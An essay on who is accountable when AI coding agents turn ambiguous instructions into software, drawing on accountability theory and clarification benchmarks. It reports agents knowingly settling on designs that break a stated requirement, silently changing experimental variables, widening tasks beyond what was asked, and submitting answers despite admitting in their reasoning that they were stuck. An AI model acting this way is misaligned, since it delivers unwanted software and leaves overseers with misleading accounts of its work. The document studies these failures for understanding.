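# Accountability for decisions made by AI systems that execute natural-language specifications literally

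## Specifications, agents and accountability: the background

A specification describes what a piece of software should do. For most of the history of computing, programmers turned specifications into code themselves. Now many people write the specification in ordinary language and give it to an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a terminal, a database or a code repository (the shared store of a project's code and its history). The agent writes the code and, in some setups, also runs it.

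Specifications written in ordinary language leave gaps. A shop owner who asks for a page where customers can cancel their orders may not have thought about orders already on the van. Whether customers can cancel those is an open choice, a point of behaviour that the specification does not settle and that someone or something must decide. If the owner does not decide, the agent does, and when the choice turns out badly, somebody must answer for the resulting refunds.

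An organisation that works this way has to decide what to govern once its staff no longer read all the code. It also has to decide how to divide responsibility for an error between the people involved and the AI when an instruction was ambiguous and the result was wrong.

Agents are often criticised for executing instructions literally, which means following the wording without correcting it towards what the author probably meant. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to let customers cancel their orders. An agent that allowed cancellation even after the parcel had been delivered would be executing the instruction literally. An agent that blocked cancellation after dispatch would be guessing, perhaps correctly, at what the owner wanted. The difference bears on blame because the owner's wording produced the first result and the agent's guess produced the second.

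### How people made and checked software before agents

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the older arrangement in its purest form. A programmer wrote the program statement by statement, could inspect all of it at any time, and could explain how it worked to an observer, who could then check the explanation. Any error in the program was the programmer's error. *Don't Blame the Bot* (Trent, 2026), an opinion piece, makes a similar point about a payroll file. People gave the software both a goal and a method, down to the query, the validation rules and the destination of the file, and they opened the code when it failed.

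Many teams also used code review, in which someone other than the programmer who wrote a change reads it and approves it or sends it back. On platforms for storing and sharing code, such as GitHub, developers submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that is held for checking before it alters the shared code. A team can make this check a gate, meaning a compulsory check, by setting the platform to refuse any change that lacks an approval.

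Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that these controls assumed a person would remain available to explain each change. (Both work for JFrog, a software company, and they propose their own record-keeping scheme in the paper.) Each commit, or saved set of changes, carried its author's name. An auditor who found a fault months later could ask the author what the change was for and the reviewer why it had seemed acceptable. One weakness was that an approval never recorded what the reviewer had understood.

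### What changes when an agent writes the code

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) opens with a now ordinary case. Someone gives a coding agent a task. The agent produces a change, signs the commit as its own work and submits a pull request. A developer looks through the proposal, accepts it and merges it into the shared code, and the software later fails in use. In this case a person at least read the change. In other teams the developer skims it or reads only the test results, and at least one vendor documents a product in which an agent approves changes below a risk threshold that a person set once.

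An agent works from more than the user's typed request. Its prompt, the whole text that the model receives for a task, includes standing instructions that the user may never see. Many projects also keep an instruction file with the code, often named AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of each task. The user, the colleague who wrote the instruction file and the vendor (the company that supplies the model or the agent product) may therefore all have influenced how the agent settles a choice that the request leaves open.

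An agent's autonomy is the range of actions it may take without a person's approval. The deploying organisation, which sets the agent to work and grants its permissions, fixes that range. Trent contrasts two versions of the same job. "Clean up the environment" leaves nearly everything open. The better version tells the agent to delete records older than 90 days from a test dataset, never to touch live data or backups, and to stop and ask if the number of rows exceeds a set limit. This version settles several choices in advance and narrows the agent's autonomy on paper, though an agent that still has the password to the live database can still delete it.

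De La Cruz (2026), in *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, describes the wider shift as one from writing code to stating intent and supervising the agents that act on it. The study interprets talks, essays, posts and published research, so it is good evidence of how prominent people in the field describe their work but weaker evidence of how much of that work has changed.

Two published counts indicate how much software AI now drafts, though they measure different things. Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), an April post by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the share of the company's new code that was generated by AI and approved by engineers at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn. The figure covers one company and does not show how closely engineers read the code they approved. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the platform's report on its own activity, counted pull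 requests instead of code. More than 40% of those opened in September 2026, about 110 million, began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. A pull request is only a proposed change, and EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that the report's totals do not assess the software's quality.

AI World (2026) found a lower figure in a million repositories of critical open-source software, where agents co-authored 10% of pull requests in May 2026, up from 2% the previous October. It covers an earlier month and a different set of projects, so the two results need not conflict. Kainan and Hershman warn against treating company figures such as Google's as an industry consensus. All three counts show an increase, which gives reviewers more work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found in data from 718 firms that review had become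 a bottleneck where agents were in use.

Volume is one difficulty. Another is that once the agent's session ends, a developer can't ask why it made a choice, as they could with a colleague. They can ask a new session to explain the code, but the explanation will be a fresh reading unless someone kept the record of the first session and can match it to the change.

### Causing, being responsible, being accountable, being liable

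Suppose an employee tells an agent to clean up the environment, and the agent deletes a backup that the company needed. People discussing the incident will probably use the word "responsible" for several different ideas without distinguishing them.

Causation is a matter of fact, and an outcome usually has more than one cause. The agent's command removed the files. The employee's vague instruction led to that command, and the administrator made it possible by giving the agent access to the backups. All three contributed to the loss, but that alone doesn't show who is to blame.

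Someone is morally responsible for an outcome if others may fairly blame or praise them for it. A person can help cause an outcome without being responsible for it. Matthias gives the example of a NASA technician on Earth who steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. The technician's commands helped to put it there, but the technician could not see the hole or react in time, so Matthias holds that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost.

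Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences. In the backup case, it might fall on the head of the department, who never saw the instruction. Liability is a narrower, legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. The company may owe its customers money under a contract regardless of any conclusion about the employee, and it may owe them nothing even after inexcusable carelessness.

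The confusion comes partly from vocabulary. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), notes that French, German, Spanish, Japanese and several other languages have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not separate it from "responsibility". In English, writers have stretched the word to cover transparency, fairness, efficiency and good conduct in general. Bovens objects that such a broad concept is hard to test against a real institution because its parts have no common scale, so he defines accountability narrowly.

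### Bovens's definition, part by part

Bovens wrote about the government of the European Union, but the definition also applies fairly well to a software team. Accountability is a relationship between an actor, the individual or organisation that must explain itself, and a forum, which receives the explanation. The forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. It need not employ the actor or have given the actor the job, as when a company appears before a court.

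The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a particular forum, and is not free to give whatever account it pleases. Publicity and information released to the general public do not meet this obligation. The obligation may be formal, such as a legal duty to report, or informal, and an organisation can impose it on itself by inviting an audit.

The forum can ask whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. It can then pass judgement, favourable or not, and the actor may face consequences. Some scholars think that reporting and debate are enough without consequences. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of facing them separates being held to account from merely volunteering information, but he does not require that they actually follow. They can include a fine, a dismissal or bad publicity, and a body other than the forum may impose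 them, as when an ombudsman exposes a fault and parliament acts on it.

Bovens treats transparency as a prerequisite for accountability but distinguishes the two, since information can be open without any forum examining it. When an agent writes software, a complete log of its actions is therefore useful material for an account, but somebody must still have the duty to give that account, and somebody else the standing to ask for it.

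The agent itself also fits the role of actor poorly. It can produce text that reads like an explanation, but as Trent puts it, an agent cannot be fired and cannot absorb the cost of a mistake. On Bovens's terms, the actor has to be a person or an organisation, and has to justify the instruction, the permissions and the decision whether to read the result, as well as the faulty line of code. Bovens adds that giving an account after the event also helps prevent mistakes. An engineer who expects to have to justify an approval later has a reason to read more carefully before approving.

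### The responsibility gap and the reply to it

If the actor must be human, there may still be cases where no human had enough control to deserve the blame, as Matthias argued two decades ago. He held that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the user, because it describes how the machine will behave. If a candle in normal use burns the house down, the user is responsible, and if the candle explodes, the maker is. But if a machine changes its own rules as it works, so that neither maker nor user could have predicted what it did on a given occasion, then neither had control, and it would be unjust to hold either responsible. If society keeps using such machines, nobody will be responsible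 for some of the harms they cause, a problem known as the responsibility gap. Matthias thought that giving the machines up was unrealistic.

One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in its building. One day it leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The maker could perhaps prove that waiting times would fall on average, but could not have foreseen or prevented this wait.

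Coding agents only partly meet the condition. Kainan and Hershman observe that an agent can handle the same request differently on the next run, so the person who typed it cannot predict the code in detail. Matthias described a similar arrangement when he discussed genetic programming, in which simulated evolution produces a program, leaving a layer of machine-generated code between the programmer and the product. He assumed that the programmer could not check that code for errors. But agents generally write in the same programming languages that people use, so a competent reviewer can read the result before it goes live. A developer who could have read a pull request and chose not to had a good deal more control than the maker of the lift.

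Matthias considered human checking in a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. If every such machine could have an expert to supervise it, he wrote, nobody would need the machine. Organisations that adopt agents for speed face a milder version of this problem. They could have someone read everything, but would lose some of the time they hoped to save. Their loss of control therefore results largely from their own decision about how much to read.

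The main reply to Matthias starts from decisions of that kind. Wood (2024), writing about autonomous weapons, argues that in almost all cases some person or group is plainly responsible for the decision to deploy the system and for everything that follows from it. Trent makes the same argument about agents in business, where people choose the goal, the tools, the data the agent can access, and whether a human must approve an irreversible step.

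Matthias had already conceded that the maker of the lift might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he called this a different point from responsibility for the particular failure. He and Wood disagree about whether responsibility for a risky decision includes responsibility for each harm that results from it. Matthias thought that a known failure rate did not settle who was responsible for a given failure, whereas Wood holds that responsibility for deployment covers the consequences too.

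The reply seems strongest where the harm came from an obvious use of a permission. An organisation that lets an agent delete a live database can hardly claim to be surprised when the agent deletes it, whatever steps led there. The reply is weaker where the agent subtly misread an ambiguous sentence. The manager who approved the deployment may never have seen the sentence, and the employee who wrote it may have thought it was clear. Even if Wood is right that some human is responsible, that doesn't settle which one, and an organisation in a hurry may blame whoever was closest to the failure. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern the moral crumple zone.

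## How an ambiguous instruction becomes a decision

An instruction in ordinary language rarely picks out one program. Many different programs would fit the words, and the agent delivers one of them.

The agent usually follows the request, the standing instructions and the project's own files where they settle how the software should behave. Where they leave a gap, it fills the gap with something plausible, often without saying so. The code it then writes has to be exact, so a database query for "inactive" customers must compare a particular column with a particular date. Once the agent has chosen the last-login column, anyone who reads the query sees a definite rule and no sign that another would have fitted the instruction equally well.

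### How instructions leave choices open

Sometimes an instruction omits a detail. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a general guide to writing prompts, includes the example of a user who asks for an outline of an essay about hummingbirds without specifying a format. The model uses Roman numerals, and Google remarks that "the model chose a format for you". In another example, the user asks the model to convert a burger order into structured data with four possible items. The user doesn't specify whether to include items the customer didn't order, and the model lists them with a quantity of zero. This hardly matters on a four-item menu, but a restaurant with a long menu would probably want them left out.

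Vague terms are harder to notice because the author may use them every day. Google advises users to check their prompts for subjective or relative words and undefined jargon. "Inactive" seems like an ordinary word, but a marketing department may use it for people who have stopped buying, and a security team for accounts that nobody has logged into.

Instructions can also conflict, particularly because an agent receives text from several people who may not have coordinated. For example, a manager may ask it to delete some records when a colleague's instruction file forbids removing anything from the live database. It is hard to predict which instruction the agent will follow. Google reports in its guide to Gemini 3 that the model sometimes ignores an instruction in order to stay in the persona that the prompt assigned to it. More reasoning does not reliably help. OpenAI's *Model guidance*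 for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, warns that extra reasoning on a task with conflicting instructions can lead to overthinking and worse output.

Finally, some background rules go unstated because everyone in the organisation knows them, such as keeping any record that a court might want. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its Claude models, suggests thinking of Claude as a "brilliant but new employee" who doesn't know the organisation's norms. It recommends showing a prompt to a colleague who has little context. If the colleague would be confused, Claude will be too. This test is good at finding muddled wording but less good at finding missing rules, because a new colleague could read "delete inactive customers" without confusion and still delete the wrong customers.

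### An example with sixteen readings

Suppose the manager of an online shop gives an agent access to the customer database and types "delete customers who have been inactive for two years". This instruction leaves at least four choices open. One is what to do with customers under legal hold, whose records the shop must keep because of a lawsuit or an investigation.

| Open choice | One reading | The other reading |
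|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "inactive" | No login for two years | No purchase for two years |
| Meaning of "delete" | Erase the record | Move the record to an archive |
| Trial accounts | Included | Left out |
| Records under legal hold | Included | Left out |

The manager's instruction to delete inactive accounts leaves four questions open: what "inactive" means, whether "delete" means erase or archive, whether to include trial accounts, and how to treat accounts under legal hold. The first two arise because the terms are vague, the third because the manager didn't mention trial accounts, and the fourth because the legal hold is a background rule. With two possible answers to each question, 16 different programs fit the instruction. If an instruction file forbids removing rows from the live database, the choice between erasing and archiving also involves a conflict between the manager's instruction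 and the file.

The readings differ only for some customers. All 16 programs remove a paying customer who last logged in and last bought something three years ago and whose record is not under legal hold. Eight erase the record and eight archive it. Only four programs remove a paying customer who last bought something three years ago but logs in every month to download old invoices, and whose record is under legal hold because the customer is suing the shop. Two of those four erase the record, which may be evidence in the case. A manager who tried the finished program on a few ordinary customers like the first would see the expected names disappear, but would not learn how the agent had settled three of the four choices.

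For a rough estimate of the risk, suppose the agent has probability p of settling each of k open choices as the manager would have. If the choices are independent, the probability that all of them come out right is p^k. With p = 0.9 and k = 4, this is about 0.66, so about one time in three the program differs from what the manager wanted in at least one respect. A longer specification might have 20 open choices, which lowers the probability to about 0.12. To have a 90% chance of getting all 20 right, the agent would need to be right about each one 99.5% of the time.

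The choices probably aren't independent. An agent that is careful enough to spare records under legal hold may also be careful enough to archive instead of erasing. If the agent gets either every choice right or every choice wrong, the probability that all are right stays at 0.9 however many choices there are. If no program contains more than one error, the probability for four choices is 0.6. The formula gives a value between these limits, and the 0.9 is an assumption. The formula also treats all errors alike. If the agent archives a record that the manager wanted erased, somebody can still erase it later, but an erased record may be impossible to recover.

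The phrase "as the manager would have done" is also a problem because the manager may never have thought about trial accounts, and so may have had no preference for the agent to match. In that case, p refers to the answer the manager would have given if asked. The agent could have asked, and several benchmarks now test that option.

### Whether agents take instructions literally

Read literally, the manager's sentence covers customers under legal hold, because they are customers, and "delete" suggests erasing. So a literal agent would destroy the evidence, and the manager's wording would be at least partly to blame. But even a literal agent can't tell from the sentence whether "inactive" refers to logins or purchases, so it has to get that from somewhere else.

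The claim that agents are literal has some support from the companies that make them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that earlier models had interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, whereas the new one "takes the instructions literally". Prompts written for the older models could therefore produce unexpected results. *Working with Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic's guide for ordinary users, warns that the model may follow standing instructions such as "be brief" more precisely than before. Anthropic had already said in 2025 that it had trained its Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely, and that customers who liked how earlier models went "above and beyond" might have to request it.

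Later descriptions are more mixed. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* suggests that a single model can both follow instructions literally and go beyond them. It says that a model asked to review code and "only report high-severity issues" might follow that instruction literally and report less, but it also warns that Opus 5 can widen a task, add steps nobody requested, or apply its own judgement about what the task should be.

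OpenAI's account of how its models handle ambiguous instructions has changed from model to model. It described GPT-5.5 as interpreting prompts "in a literal and thorough manner". OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* said that the next model was better at inferring the user's underlying goal from context, and advised developers to tell it which important ambiguities should prompt a question. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* says that the current model, GPT-6.2 Astra, sometimes responds to an unclear request by suggesting what it could do next and waiting for the user to agree.

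Google's guide to Gemini 3, which is no longer its newest model, describes a similar mix of applying instructions too broadly and not following them. If a user asks "What was the profit? Do not infer", the model may apply "Do not infer" so broadly that it fails to do basic arithmetic. Yet in a complex request, it may ignore a prohibition that appears too early in the prompt. And if the user gives it a false premise, such as that crabs are fictional, the model may rely instead on what it learned in training.

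These descriptions are the vendors' advice to developers. They give no figures for how often each behaviour occurs, and they mostly compare a model with the same company's previous one. They show that agents vary in how literally they follow instructions, but not whether a Claude model is more literal than a GPT model.

In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) describes running unusual machine-learning experiments with Claude and finding that the model followed instructions too strictly. When Breunig made an offhand remark or asked a question meant for later, Claude would change many variables in the next run without saying so. Breunig then had to find the changes and repeat the run. GPT and the Chinese GLM models caused similar trouble. By contrast, simple prompts had often been enough for ordinary web development.

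The complaints that the model sticks too closely to the words and that it takes too many liberties can both be true, because the model follows its instructions where they exist and falls back on defaults from its training where they don't. Breunig's stray remark was part of the instructions, so Claude acted on it. The instructions didn't include the rule that an experimenter should change one thing at a time, so Claude followed its default and made many changes at once. Web development went better because the model's defaults already suited it.

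If this explanation is right, writing down the missing rule should help. Breunig wrote instructions on scientific method, including one to freeze the variables and try a single change at a time, and the silent changes largely stopped. This is one practitioner's experience, not a controlled comparison, but it fits what the vendors describe.

It also means the vendor helps shape choices that look like the agent's own. Breunig points out that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic help set the defaults, so their brief prompts work well, while other people have to specify anything they want done differently. In the shop's case, if the model had learned from its training data that inactivity usually means a lack of logins, it would probably check logins for every shop that gave it the same sentence, including those that cared only about purchases.

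The deploying organisation can change the defaults too. When a user asks "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only suggest them, even if the user wanted it to make them. Anthropic offers developers two standing instructions for this. One tells Claude to infer the most useful action and proceed, and the other tells it to offer information and recommendations until the user clearly requests a change. An employee who types an ambiguous sentence may get an edited file in one product and a list of ideas in another, because of a paragraph that somebody else wrote and the employee has never seen.

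OpenAI suggests a compromise for long tasks. The model makes "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and states them, but stops to check before doing anything irreversible or destructive. Under that instruction, the agent in the shop might archive the customers and report that it had taken "inactive" to mean no login. The manager could then easily correct it. Anthropic similarly recommends telling Opus 5 to say so in a sentence if a request seems mistaken, then continue with the task as asked instead of "quietly narrowing, widening, or transforming it".

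Authors can also narrow the gap by giving a reason. Anthropic compares "NEVER use ellipses" with a version explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. Claude can generalise from the explanation, presumably to other symbols the engine can't pronounce. In the shop's case, "to reduce the load on the live database" would have suggested archiving, while "because our privacy policy promises it" would have suggested erasing.

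### When the agent departs from wording it has understood

Where an instruction is explicit, its wording usually determines what the agent does, but there are exceptions. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied one that they call specification satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. It occurs when an agent considers a choice that meets a stated requirement but commits to another that doesn't, accepting the second on the basis of a premise that the task description doesn't support.

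In one example, an agent worked on a library that converts raw data into typed objects. When some fields fail to convert, a method called refine should fix them with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted correctly. The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which would have been right. It then switched to a design that merged all the original data with the new, because this would keep an old error message, though the task did not mention keeping it. This design could overwrite good fields. In its reasoning, the agent described it as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

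That agent had reinterpreted the requirement, one of four types of reason that Wang and Zhang distinguish. An agent may also narrow the scope by assuming that some situations won't arise, lower the standard by accepting a weaker version of the requirement, or see a conflict with another requirement and compromise on one of them. In the shop, an agent would narrow the scope if it knew about legal holds but assumed that no inactive customer would be under one.

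To find out how common this is, Wang and Zhang had agents work through the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs. Just before each agent wrote code, they asked it to list any requirements it had concluded it could handle differently from what the task stated. They found reports of satisficing in 61 tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna, a small OpenAI model, and in 105 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The most frequent reason was reinterpretation for the OpenAI model and narrowed scope for DeepSeek's.

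These figures measure what the agents reported before they started coding, not how many requirements the finished programs broke. Wang and Zhang also counted reports in which the agent was still undecided. Two AI models labelled the reports, and one of the researchers checked only the items on which the models disagreed. Even so, the reports suggest that agents quite often notice what a requirement demands and consider doing something else.

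Asking an agent to look for its own mistakes helps little, because it has already accepted its reason for the choice and doesn't flag it as a mistake. Wang and Zhang tried three existing self-correction methods with GPT-5.6-Luna, which completed 44.25% of tasks without them. Two methods raised that share by about two percentage points, and the third, which checks the output against each requirement in turn, didn't raise it.

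Their own method, SATISFIX, starts with a small deception. The agent receives a message, supposedly from the people who wrote the task and may revise it, asking where it concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, what it chose and why. Because the message presents reporting a departure as a way to help improve the description, the agent can mention one without judging it to be wrong. The agent later receives an apology and learns that the first message did not come from the task's writers and that the task has not changed. It must then list the alternatives to each choice, check them against the task description, and decide again.

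With SATISFIX, the average success rate over four runs rose to 50.22% for GPT-5.6-Luna, from 53.32% to 57.08% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 42.26% to 47.79% for Qwen3.8-27B. In a separate comparison, removing the pretended advisory role lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate to that of the unaided agent. This evidence is weaker than the averages because the comparison used single runs and the difference was about seven tasks. The method may also be less effective when there are many choices to reconsider. On the 36 tasks where DeepSeek V4 Flash reported three or more such choices, it did worse with SATISFIX than without it.

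"Literally" is a poor description of these failures. In the refine example, the specification was clear enough and the agent's reasoning contained a fair reading of it, so an organisation that blamed the author for imprecise wording would be blaming the wrong person.

### Rules that the agent passes over

An agent that satisfices has at least noticed the requirement. Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, studied a job in which the agent often didn't seem to notice what was required. Alves maintains a shopping mall management system that has been in use for over two decades. It is written in Visual Basic 6, which its maker stopped supporting in 2008. The researchers asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.6, to rewrite 12 of the system's features in C#. They gave it several instruction files, one standard prompt and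 the old code, which was in effect the specification. Nobody intervened while the agent worked.

Alves had listed 160 business rules and 171 database operations in the old version, and found that 70% of them survived. The rate averaged 92% for the six simplest features and 47% for the two most complex. Each of the simplest features had between 11 and 15 rules and operations, and only one of the six features came out complete. This roughly fits the earlier formula, p^k, which gives about 0.37 for p = 0.92 and k = 12, or about two complete features out of six.

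Of the 100 items that weren't carried over correctly, the agent had left out 94 and implemented six wrongly, although all of them were in files it could read. Some of the omissions would have mattered a good deal. In the old system, when a purchase request needed a manager's approval, the software emailed the approvers and kept the request pending until they acted. The new version saved every request as open and didn't email anyone.

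Alves and colleagues found that the agent generally carried over explicit rules, such as a validation in an obvious place, and lost implicit ones. For example, the old code blocked the deletion of certain consumption codes, but the agent missed one of the conditions, which depended on a setting that the program loaded from the database at startup. A rule's location mattered more than the size of the feature. A negotiation feature with 4,158 lines kept 92% of its business rules because they were together in well-organised files. A brand-management feature with only 926 lines kept 67%, and one of the lost rules was a filter in the code for a form.

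This was one system, with one attempt at each feature. Opus 4.7 has since replaced Opus 4.6, and a newer agent might miss less. The main judgements look fairly solid, since a second engineer who checked the 160 business rules agreed with Alves on 149. One disagreement concerned a check that no two mobile devices had the same identification number. The agent had written the check correctly, but the routines for adding or updating a device never called it. The second engineer counted the rule as present, and Alves counted it as missing.

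Alves and colleagues advise developers to state important restrictions explicitly instead of leaving the agent to infer them. This works for restrictions that somebody remembers, but in a system more than 20 years old, some may exist only in the code.

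## Asking before building: what clarification recovers

People who can't list every restriction in advance may still recognise one when asked about it. The manager who told the agent to delete inactive customers never mentioned legal holds, but could probably have answered a question about them in seconds. A clarification is a question like this that the agent asks a person before it settles an open choice. It is about what the software should do, whereas a permission prompt is about whether the agent may take a particular action.

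Answering questions takes time, and an agent that asked about every open choice would save nobody any work. So it needs some way to decide which choices to ask about.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the agent's best guess has probability p of matching what the person wants. A wrong guess would cost L, and interrupting the person would cost c. If the person can answer, the agent should ask when

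(1 − p) × L > c

The left side is the expected cost of guessing. In the shop, suppose the agent has a 90% chance of guessing right and a question takes up £5 of the manager's time. If the agent plans to archive the records, a mistake might cost £20 to reverse. Guessing then costs £2 on average, so the agent should go ahead. If it plans to erase them and a mistake would cost £2,000, guessing costs £200 on average, so the agent should ask. Guessing would be cheaper only if the agent were more than 99.75% sure.

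A question helps only if the person knows the answer and the agent understands it. If that happens with probability q, and the agent otherwise falls back on its guess, the condition becomes q × (1 − p) × L > c. If q is one half, asking before erasing is still worth £100. Putting several questions in one message also lowers c per question, because the person stops work only once.

The probability p is hard to estimate. An agent that has silently taken "inactive" to mean "hasn't logged in" may put its chance of error near zero, which gives it no reason to ask. Asking a model whether a text is ambiguous doesn't solve this. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, tested models on 1,304 short programming tasks they had rewritten to be ambiguous. The models flagged many of the ambiguities, but they also raised false alarms and often couldn't locate the problem.

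The same models often wrote incompatible programs when given the same text more than once. When a requirement said that a list should be "filtered by" a threshold, one program kept the items above it and another kept the rest. An agent could perhaps draft the code several times and ask about any point where the drafts behave differently, though it would still miss gaps in the requirements that it filled the same way every time.

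### How much asking recovers

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking questions helps coding agents on fairly realistic work. Its 100 tasks were built from jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, each of which had paid at least $4,000 in total. Several of the researchers work for Upwork. In each task, a coding agent received an incomplete request and some project files. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, played the client and answered from the complete requirements, and a supervising model checked each reply before the agent saw it. The agent could ask any number of questions, but only before it started to build. It passed a task only if its software passed all the acceptance tests, which check whether the software does what the client required.

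Two of the agents attempted the tasks under three conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of tasks with no client contact, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash, a small Chinese model, passed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions therefore closed 62% of the gap between no contact and complete requirements for Luna, and just over half for GLM.

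The scores without client contact may exaggerate the harm done by guessing. The tests expected particular commands, inputs and outputs, which an agent often had to learn from the client, so some agents may have built sensible software that the tests couldn't run. This problem affects the difference between asking and having the complete requirements less, because the researchers told the agents to ask about such details.

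Across the nine models, the pass rate after asking ranged from 39% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 67% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5 reached 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 60%. With 100 tasks, each figure has a margin of error of about nine or ten points, so the order of the leaders is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra also helped write the requirements, tests and reference solutions, which could have favoured it.

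Luna scored 75% with complete requirements, while GPT-6 Astra, the best model, scored 67% after asking about incomplete ones. That difference is small enough to be chance, but Astra cost about 50 times as much per task when both models had to ask. An organisation may therefore gain as much from better specifications as from a better agent.

Much of the remaining loss probably came from questions the agents never asked. In typical conversations, they stopped after fully drawing out 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, agents later misdescribed it 3% to 6% of the time.

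Sometimes an agent explained a requirement correctly and still failed to implement it. In one task, Luna correctly explained that a malformed history should produce an error and that a valid but empty one should produce an empty result. But its code converted the input to a list before checking it, which turned an invalid input into a valid empty list, so no error appeared. Across the models, 6% to 8% of requirements had a correct explanation but code that failed the test. A manager who read only the explanations could not have detected these failures.

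Li and colleagues also let Luna and GLM keep asking questions while they wrote the code. Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suggest that the agents mixed up their earlier assumptions with the newer answers.

### Whether agents ask unprompted

SWE-Clar told its agents to clarify the request, so its results don't show whether they would have asked unprompted. Four other benchmarks come closer to testing that, but most of their published results are for models that their makers have since replaced.

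*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems. It told each model to ask one question at a time if it found an ambiguity and otherwise to return the code. The tasks required 1.65 questions on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 and GPT-5 asked 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many of its questions missed the deleted details. Extra reasoning didn't help, as Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions with it. When a problem was missing two details, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time. The other three models tested were GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, and newer models have since replaced all six.

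Some of that silence may have been reasonable. Fang and colleagues describe one failure in which they had deleted a sentence saying that a stack of cards always contained at least one card. The remaining text still said that the stack started with 100 cards, but the model started with none. In another failure, they had deleted an example of a shortest palindrome, but the text still asked for the shortest one. A careful reader would not have needed to ask a question in either case.

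In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) got a much better result by encouraging the agents to clarify. They made 2,250 ambiguous tasks by removing the goal or a technical condition, or by replacing a precise term with a vague one. Eleven agents from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 generation or earlier, all since superseded, covered between 77% and 87% of the key points in their first reply. They differed more in longer conversations, where GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing conditions and CodeLlama-70B recovered 39%. The agents found vague terms hardest, presumably because a word like "fast" doesn't look like missing information.

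So these older models could often ask a good question when encouraged to, but were less likely to otherwise. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues tested this directly in *Ambig-SWE* (2025) by varying the encouragement. They took 500 reports of real software faults and had GPT-4o write a vaguer version of each. They gave an agent either the full report or the vague one, and told it either that it could ask if anything was unclear (the neutral prompt) or that asking was critical to success (the strong prompt). In the table, a missed question means the agent had a vague report and didn't ask, and a needless question means it had a full report and asked anyway.

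| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When the prompt didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any. Strong encouragement to ask made Claude Sonnet 4 better at judging when to do so, but it made Llama ask about nearly everything and had no effect on Qwen. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so they would have missed those from an agent that explored for longer first. All six models are now old, but the results still show that a standing instruction can determine whether a model asks the user or guesses.

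In a separate test that required the agents to ask questions, the Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek asked about implementation details that the person reporting a fault often wouldn't know, so those questions had a low q in the rule.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) made the gaps harder to spot. Its 300 tasks, half database queries and half changes to existing software, contain 1,131 missing, ambiguous or contradictory details. For example, one query has to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". The agents knew a person was available and were told to ask about anything they couldn't resolve themselves. A simulated person answered only questions that targeted a planted gap and replied "irrelevant question" to the rest.

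In April, the four models that the researchers tested solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the details, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask for them. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.6. But in 45% of the cases that the researchers classed as alignment failures, Opus acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

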